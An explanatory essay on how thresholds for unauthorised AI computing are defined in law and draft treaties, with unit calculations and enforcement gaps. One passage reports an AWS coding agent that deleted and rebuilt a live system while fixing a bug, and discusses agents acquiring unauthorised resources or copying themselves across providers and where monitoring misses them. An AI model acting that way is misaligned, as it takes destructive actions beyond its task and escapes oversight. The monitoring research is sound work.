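# Defining unauthorised computing power for AI before it can be policed: thresholds, detection and disputes

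## What counts as unauthorised computing, and how computing is measured

Companies train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The chips are expensive and few firms can make them, so people who want governments to limit AI often propose limiting the chips, or the amount of calculation anyone may do with them. Writers on the subject call computing that breaks such a limit unauthorised, illicit or rogue.

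Whether computing power is unauthorised depends on the rules that apply to it, not on the hardware. A data centre with 10,000 chips is unauthorised only if a rule required its owner to declare it, license it or keep certain people away from it, and the owner did not. On 20 November 2026, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), US President Donald Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If that remark became law, a data centre that an American company was already building in Norway would become unauthorised, even though its hardware had not changed.

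No treaty in force caps the chips a country may hold or the computing it may spend on a model, so there is as yet no international rule to break. The closest thing to a negotiation is between the United States and China, and it has so far mostly produced agreements to keep talking. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump said after that summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The incident channel was still not operating a few days before the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US broadcaster VOA (2026) reported.

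After Shenzhen, Trump announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ could not report what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if it were written down and monitored, it would govern decisions to use force, not the quantity of computing. In the United States, six companies agreed dates with the White House on 3 December for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls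 under an AI accord. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) limits computing.

### Four senses of "unauthorised"

People use the word for four situations that call for quite different rules.

An owner may break a rule by failing to declare hardware. A treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, would require owners to declare any set of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s. A firm that kept 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse would break that rule even if it used them only to forecast the weather.

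Computing can also be unauthorised when the hardware is registered but its operator uses it for something forbidden. Suppose a licence allows a data centre only to run existing models for customers, and the operator uses some of the chips to train a new and more powerful model. The chip count and paperwork would still be correct, so an inspector would have to work out what the chips were calculating to discover the breach.

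In other cases computing is unauthorised because of who the customer is, even though the chips, the building and the calculation may be identical to those of a permitted customer. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best American chips can try to rent them in a data centre in a third country. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department took steps against this on 16 November 2026. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments therefore disagree over whether such renting is evasion or a trade China is entitled to.

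Finally, someone may use computing without the permission of whoever owns or operates it. The familiar case is a thief who gets a company's cloud password and mines cryptocurrency at the company's expense. A newer worry is AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, writing code and issuing commands without a person approving each one.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could notice AI systems operating beyond human control. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in security, open-source intelligence and related fields. One pattern it recommends monitoring is an AI system acquiring resources beyond those its operators authorised. In the incident it describes in most detail, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a routine bug to fix in December 2025.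 The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. This incident doesn't fit the pattern, because the agent used access it already had and, on the paper's account, took over no extra hardware.

Bollinger and colleagues also draw on the Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that has documented hundreds of incidents from publicly shared conversation logs. They treat these incidents as precursors to loss of control, and wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world case of it. By December the White House accord included the same concern, and its signatories promised to announce a process for controls that would stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted by CNA.

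A rule about cluster size would not detect any of this, because it counts the chips at a site. When the Amazon agent wiped the live system, the number of chips and their owner stayed the same. If an agent ran copies of itself on small amounts of computing rented from a dozen providers, each provider's cluster would stay the same size and might be validly licensed. For detecting this kind of activity, the specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few companies that run the strongest models, supplemented by checks for unusual bills. That method works less well when an agent runs entirely on a local machine, because much less of its activity is visible from outside.

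### The "rogue datacenter"

The phrase "rogue datacenter" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has argued for some two decades that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. On 29 March 2023 TIME published his response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters, track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that run most AI), and cap the computing anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be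 willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Some readers took this as a proposal for nuclear strikes. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky answered that he meant a conventional attack on a data centre in a country that had not signed the agreement, and that the allies should go ahead even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He accepted his critics' point that most international agreements bind only those who sign them. He wrote that an alliance that struck non-signatories would be extraordinary, though he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor.

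He returned to the phrase in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He describes the airstrike as a state using force to protect a ban that already works, and contrasts it with a man driving a truck bomb into one data centre while all the others keep running. His example is North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats would first tell the North Korean government plainly what would happen, and conventional weapons would follow only if that failed.

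This fits awkwardly with the idea that "unauthorised" means "in breach of a rule". A country that never signed has broken no promise, so its data centre is rogue under a rule that other countries made. (In the North Korean example, the theft is also an ordinary breach.) Yudkowsky answers that the danger crosses borders whether or not a country has consented, which seems hard to dispute if he is right about the danger. But the 2023 article also doesn't give the number that somebody ordering an airstrike would need, referring only to "large" clusters and "large" training runs.

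### Training, post-training and inference

Anyone setting the number must first decide which activity to count. A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters, which are set through training. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch so that the model predicts the next token better.

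Post-training is any further training after that first large run. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and is adjusted to favour whatever led to success. Inference means running the model to answer a question or carry out a task. Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training, since the model has to produce its attempts (inference) before developers can train it on them.

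A rule of thumb connects these activities to quantities of computing. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 operations. In training they must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that costs about 4 more. So for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

training computing ≈ 6 × N × D

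Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 200 billion operations per token. The same amount of computing used for training would therefore let the model read and write about 50 trillion tokens. An observer who knew only the number of operations could not tell whether they had been used to train a model or to run one.

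### Units

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures how much computing a training run used, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures how fast hardware can compute. People often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" is used for both. The difference matters to inspectors because they can work out a cluster's maximum speed from a list of its parts, but to establish the total FLOP used, they need records of what ran and for how long.

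A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but the numbers coarser. The H100, the usual yardstick, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 can therefore perform up to twice as many FLOP on the same chips in the same time. If a legal threshold in FLOP does not mention precision, the developer could reach it in as little as half the time, even though each operation is cruder.

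US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves. TPP therefore rates the chip regardless of the number format its user chooses.

Much of the policy literature uses a cruder unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one H100 at 16-bit precision, so NVIDIA's older A100, at 312 trillion FLOP/s, counts as about a third. The unit makes it easy to add up mixed collections of chips, but it doesn't account for their other differences. The H200, which The Straits Times describes as the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, matches the H100 in 16-bit speed but has 141 gigabytes of memory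 against 80. It therefore counts as one H100-equivalent by speed, although it would count as nearly 1.8 by memory. Large models need a great deal of memory to run, so the choice between measuring speed and measuring memory affects which clusters a rule covers.

Megawatts measure the electricity a site draws. This measure is useful for monitoring a site from outside, since power lines and cooling equipment are hard to hide completely. But power draw alone is a poor guide to computing, because newer chips do more work per watt and a bitcoin mine can draw as much power as an AI cluster.

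An example with 10,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision for 30 days shows how the units relate. It assumes that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, a share that engineers call utilisation, because chips in real training runs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

- Maximum speed: 10,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Speed achieved: 0.4 × 9.89 × 10^18 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP/s
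- Seconds in 30 days: 2.59 million
- Total: 3.96 × 10^18 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. The other processors, network equipment and cooling bring the site's total to roughly 10 megawatts.

The same total can come from very different installations:

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Rough power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51 years | 16 kilowatts |
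| 1,000 | 300 days | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 30 days | 10 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 100 megawatts |

These figures assume 40 per cent utilisation for every cluster, which overstates what the largest could do, because keeping 100,000 chips busy on one job is difficult. They still show that a limit on total training compute is a different rule from a limit on cluster size, because 1,000 chips running for most of a year can do as much computation as 10,000 chips running for a month.

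### Covering too much and missing too much

A definition of unauthorised computing can cover harmless computing or miss dangerous computing, and reducing one error usually increases the other. A rule that required a licence for any cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more would cover a company that used such a cluster only to answer customers' questions with an old, well-understood model. It would miss a developer who took longer to train a dangerous model on 1,000 chips. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would cover that developer, but also many firms and laboratories whose work raises no concern.

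Whether it is worse to miss a dangerous project or restrict a harmless one depends largely on what one believes about AI. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky considered exempting models trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he asks for a line drawn "sharply and conservatively", because nobody knows how much further AI can advance before disaster. If a single missed project could kill everyone, losing some biology research matters far less. Trump, who called the technology "almost completely good" in remarks reported by VOA, has good reason to worry more about restricting harmless projects.

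The threshold also has to suit the penalty. One that is good enough for deciding whom to audit may be far too loose for deciding whom to attack. Auditing a harmless data centre wastes a week of the auditor's time and annoys the owner, while a missile strike on it kills people and may start a war, possibly a nuclear one by Yudkowsky's own account of the risks. Counting chips or megawatts cannot make the threshold precise enough for an attack, because neither figure shows what the chips are doing.

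## Thresholds written into law

Several governments have written computing thresholds into law, mostly to decide which AI developers must report to a regulator. President Joe Biden set the first American thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and the European Union included one in its AI Act in 2024. California followed in 2025 with SB 53, and New York with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

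| Text | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations for a model, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster | Reports to the US Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, risk assessment, security measures | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
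| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | Published July 2025, not binding |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public reports and incident reports, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer would need 100,000 H100s for a month to reach 10^26 operations, but only 100 to reach 10^23.

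### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could themselves escape human control. A model still met this definition if it had safeguards. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what training they had planned or under way, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

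The order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models and clusters had to be reported and to keep the definitions up to date. Its own thresholds applied only until the Secretary did so. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. If a developer had mixed gene sequences into a much larger body of ordinary text, the general threshold of 10^26 operations would have applied instead.

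Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power, whatever they used it for. A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". The links could be indirect, so if machine A connected to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster.

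The order left unclear how many chips would reach its threshold. Its definition of a floating-point operation did not specify how many bits the numbers must have, or whether to count sparsity, a feature that lets the H100 skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Chip makers often advertise speeds that count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them.

| Operations counted | Speed of one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 per second | Rough power draw |
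|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 trillion per second | 101,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion per second | 51,000 | 50 megawatts |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 trillion per second | 25,000 | 25 megawatts |

The same sentence of the order can therefore describe clusters that differ fourfold in size. "Theoretical maximum" suggests measuring in the fastest format, which gives the smallest cluster. "For training AI" suggests a larger one, because developers have done most of their training in 16-bit arithmetic and seldom use sparsity for it. The owner of 60,000 H100s and an official could have disagreed in good faith about whether the duty to report applied. A threshold of 1.6 billion in TPP, the measure in US export rules, would have avoided the dispute between 8 and 16 bits, since it gives about 101,000 H100s in either format.

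The ambiguity matters much less for the 10^26 threshold on models, because training a given model on given data takes the same number of operations in 8 bits as in 16. But officials have to know the number format when they convert operations per second into a number of chips.

On the 16-bit reading, the two thresholds fit together well. A cluster with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the register would have listed the sites that could train a reportable model in about a month. It would have missed slower sites, such as one with 25,000 H100s, which could reach 10^26 in just under four months working in 16 bits. It would also have missed a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities, because a reportable cluster had to be in a single data centre.

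After Trump revoked Biden's order, a July 2025 order used the size of a data centre to decide which projects the government would try to speed up (Federal Register, 2025). It covered facilities needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about what 100,000 H100s draw. A site that Biden's order would have put on a register could now get government help to open sooner.

### The EU AI Act

The European law has two tiers. Developers of "general-purpose" models, those that can competently do a wide range of tasks, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. (Articles 53 and 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose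 AI models* reproduces, contain these duties.)

The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to the upper tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of 27 July 2026), a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. This presumption is weaker than a definition because the developer can try to show that it is wrong.

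Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should estimate the total before the large training run starts, report it to two significant figures, and explain how it arrived at the figure. If the developer complies, the Commission can learn of a large model before it exists.

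The company can send arguments against the classification with its notice. It must prove that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for instance with forecast or actual test scores. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, since the guidelines treat safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model lacks it. The company's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the company, which must notify again if the facts change substantially.

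The Commission can also place a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations in the upper tier. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. This procedure and the one for exempting models above the threshold are meant to correct misclassifications, but someone has to argue each case. Because "high-impact" means at least as capable as the most advanced models, the standard rises every year while the threshold stays at 10^25.

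Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to keep up with the technology, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own firms, and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although he expected tens of models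 to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The July 2026 text still had the original number.

The Act sets no number for the lower tier, so the Commission supplied one in its guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The consultation draft had set the threshold at 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover. The number is only an indicator, so a system that can only transcribe speech falls outside the tier even at 10^24, and an unusually versatile model falls inside it below 10^23.

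Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a developer's duties if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier can use up to 10^25 without taking on those duties. A modification of 5 × 10^24 would create no new duties, although it is fifty times the threshold at which a model built from scratch counts as general-purpose.

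If the modifier doesn't know the original total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit instead at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. The same modification of 5 × 10^24 would then exceed the limit, and the modifier would have to notify the Commission. So whether the modifier has a duty can depend on how much the original developer chose to publish. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach a third now and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

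The guidelines are clearer than Biden's order was about numerical precision, because they count every operation equally, whatever the number format. They accept estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 operations has nothing to report yet, even though the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

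### California, New York and Illinois

California returned to the threshold in Biden's order. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Which operations should count towards such totals is disputed, in Europe as well. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

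Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. It must also report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

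The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it acknowledged in the same findings that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too. But revenue is an odd measure of who is at the frontier. A start-up can raise billions from investors, train a model as large as any competitor's and sell very little. Such a company would have the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

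New York's original RAISE Act used a test closer to the computing itself, applying to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to the law-firm commentary on Mondaq. A start-up that had spent $300 million on training and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under that test, but is not under the final one. Hochul had objected that the bill put broad duties on large models without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

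The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI, however much computing they use. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

Both California and New York provide for reviews. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether anyone else can verify this. Only the legislature can change the threshold, though, so it could remain unchanged for years after the department calls it obsolete. New York's new AI office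 must include any recommended changes in its annual reports, the first due in 2028.

### What counts as a breach

None of these texts makes any quantity of computing illegal. A company could use 10^27 operations to train a model, ten times the American threshold, without breaking the law in Europe, California or New York, as long as it carried out the duties that followed. Since Trump revoked Biden's order, no threshold in force applies to hardware. A company that owns a data centre with 200,000 chips and only rents them out has nothing to declare under the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if a tenant trains a frontier model there.

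A developer that crosses a threshold without reporting it has committed a reporting violation. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. European fines can be larger, at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

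Two provisions do somewhat more than require paperwork. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a licence, because it forbids even training a model without the statement. But the statement has to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus whatever else the regulator requires, and the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is safe. In Europe, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission can require a company to reduce risks, and can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. Withdrawal would keep the model from European customers, but its developer could still train it outside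 Europe, for example in Texas.

These laws show how a treaty limiting computing power could define a numerical threshold, and they provide some experience of asking companies to report against one, but they set no precedent for treating a cluster or a training run as contraband.

### What regulators can learn on their own

Enforcement depends heavily on what developers declare, and some of the required declarations leave out the computing used in training. California requires developers to publish information about a new model, including its languages, its intended uses and the company's website, but not its training compute. A company with revenue below $500 million could train a model past 10^26 operations and keep it for internal use, and would have to tell the state only if a critical safety incident occurred. New York's disclosure statement need not contain a computing total either,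 though the office can ask for more information. Of the laws now in force, only the European one requires developers to report the figure.

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines, and to collect the same information from foreign resellers. Officials could then have checked a developer's declaration against its cloud provider's report. But under the interim criteria, a run had to exceed 10^26 operations and also use a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who spread the work over several smaller clusters would have met only the first condition.

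The European Commission has more ways to investigate a developer that doesn't report its model. Independent scientists on its panel can send it a "qualified alert", and companies that build on a model can complain about the model's developer. In 2025, before it could impose fines, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations, MLex reported. It can also demand information, test a model itself and designate a model that the developer failed to report. These powers work best for a model that customers already use. A scientist can test a chatbot and notice that it is suspiciously good, but can't test a model that is still in training or that its owner never lets anyone else use. In practice the Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are conversations with developers who have already come forward.

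American states depend more on insiders. California's statute protects employees who make reports, and in both states the public can report critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on a secret training run would know roughly how many chips it used and for how long. That could be the best evidence a regulator gets, but officials cannot ensure that anyone reports it.

Outsiders have trouble working out which companies a threshold covers. The think tank Brookings wrote that California's law covered about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also wrote that no existing model had reached the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which it described as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But the law covers only companies that have trained a model past that threshold or started a run intended to exceed it. Both claims could be true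 only if those companies had already started runs far larger than any before.

Even an outside observer who has found the hardware cannot easily tell whether a threshold applies. If the site has 100,000 H100s, the observer can work out its maximum speed, at least for 16-bit arithmetic, but not how long the chips ran or at what utilisation. A training run of 30 to 90 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would use between 7.7 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^26 operations. The developer might have stayed below the American threshold or reached nearly four times that level, and this range assumes that the chips were all training a single model.

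## Thresholds in draft treaties

The thresholds now in law mostly determine which developers have to file reports. Some researchers have drafted agreements under which governments would ban training above a threshold. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the draft that contains the 16-chip limit. MIRI published it in November 2025 and has since revised it.

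MIRI's *Summary* proposes an agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would make the agreement between themselves, and other countries would join later. The *Summary* concedes that neither government is worried enough to sign. It gives numbers, which Yudkowsky had not done in TIME, but calls many of them best guesses.

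### The limits on training

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | The developer needs approval and accepts monitoring | 7.3 days | 3 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on post-training, including any further training of existing models | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years | 12 days |

These times rest on the authors' own assumptions, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

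A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give the agreement's technical body access to its code and training data, along with an estimate of the total computation the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the partly trained model looked dangerous.

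That is a lot of supervision for a run as small as 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 run costs about $1 million, so a 10^22 run would cost about $10,000 if cost scales linearly with compute. A university group with 100 H100s could finish one in 28 hours. The European Commission rejected 10^22 as too low for its lower tier. Scher and colleagues accept that models of this size have so far looked harmless, but still want to monitor them, partly so that the technical body notices if small models start to become more capable.

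The outright ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the Californian one. Several companies had passed that level before the draft came out. MIRI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model and OpenAI about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, and neither model was quite at the frontier. One commenter warned that politicians might dismiss the number for this reason, but also suspected that the legal thresholds owed more to political feasibility than to any analysis of safety. The authors shared that suspicion.

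MIRI argues for a threshold of 10^24 because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. It would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It also expects a year or two to pass before any agreement takes effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 model more capable. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 isn't already enough for superintelligence.

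Anyone could go on using models that existed before the agreement, however large, because many have parameters that anybody can download and no government could recall the copies. But any further training of these models would count as post-training, which would be banned above 10^23 FLOP. A company whose model had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train could therefore add at most one five-thousandth of the original computing in a run. Under the European guidelines, a company could modify someone else's model using up to a third of the original computing before taking on a developer's duties.

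The technical body could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it judged safe, including runs above 10^24. Critics who also worry about superintelligence still think the limits would prevent too much safety research, because researchers learn more from experiments on capable models and can use those models as assistants. A defender of the draft replied that a research team short of computing power could apply to the international body for more. That might work for a government laboratory, but a graduate student with an unusual idea would probably choose a different topic rather than apply.

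The draft is clearer than Biden's order was about how to count operations. It defines the total as the higher of two figures, the equivalent number of 16-bit operations and the raw number of operations in whatever format the developer used. Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's total, since each 8-bit operation still counts as one. A developer working in 32 bits would presumably have to count each operation as two.

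### The presumption about intent

Nobody can test whether an unfinished model would one day be able to destroy humanity, so the draft treaty uses the training limits as evidence of a developer's aim. Any AI development that breaks those limits without the technical body's authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

Suppose a group of hospitals used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that reads scans, without asking the technical body, which could have authorised it as medical technology. The definition would count this as trying to build superintelligence. Unlike the European presumption, it doesn't let the hospitals rebut this with test scores. The agreement does have a separate procedure for disputes, which gives a government five days to respond to an inquiry.

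The threshold matters because the penalties can be severe. MIRI explains that if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, member countries could respond with sanctions, restrictions on assets and, in extreme cases, cyber or military attacks. They would have to exhaust the alternatives before using force, except in an emergency. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate.

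Those safeguards would very probably protect the hospitals. But they require officials to weigh the circumstances, while the presumption depends on a number that is an admitted guess. A government looking for a reason to attack a rival's data centre could claim that the presumption settled the question of intent.

### Which hardware an owner would have to declare

The draft's limits on hardware are separate from its limits on training. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is what 16 H100s have. Chips count together if any one of three conditions holds:

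- they are in the same place;
- the connections between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to work on a job together.

Biden's order required both a shared location and a fast connection, but under the draft either is enough. The draft sets the speed threshold at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

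Suppose a company keeps one eight-chip H100 server in each of three cities. If the servers run separate jobs and are linked only by ordinary office connections, the company has nothing to declare. Using all three for one job, or moving them into one building even if they stay unplugged, would make them a covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents.

The limits on speed and memory give these results for some common machines:

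| Hardware in one building | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes |
| One eight-chip B200 server | 18 | 1,440 GB | Yes |
| Two eight-chip H200 servers | 16 | 2,256 GB | Yes, because of memory |
| Three eight-chip A100 servers, 80 GB per chip | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | Yes, because of memory |

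The two H100 servers are not covered because they are exactly at both limits and the definition says "greater than". The B200, a newer NVIDIA chip, can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a laboratory that buys a single B200 server has a covered cluster, even without anything resembling a data centre.

*Article II*, the earlier treaty version of the definitions, set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents of speed but did not limit memory. The later version added the limit of 1,280 gigabytes to deter developers from splitting forbidden training across many small sites. This changes the result for the last two rows of the table. The three A100 servers run at less than half the speed limit and use chips that NVIDIA introduced in 2020, but their owner would now have to declare them. As chips with more memory replace the H100, clusters will often reach the memory limit while still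 some way below the speed limit.

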